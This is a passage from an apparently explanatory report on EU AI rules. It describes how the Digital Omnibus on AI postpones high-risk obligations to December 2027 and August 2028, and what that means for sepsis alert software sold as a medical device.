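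These duties do not apply yet. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). It postpones the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026), and the rules for high-risk AI built into products to 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026). If a sepsis alert sold in the EU counts as a high-risk medical device, its developer will have to meet the three articles from that last date, ten years after Epic released its first model.
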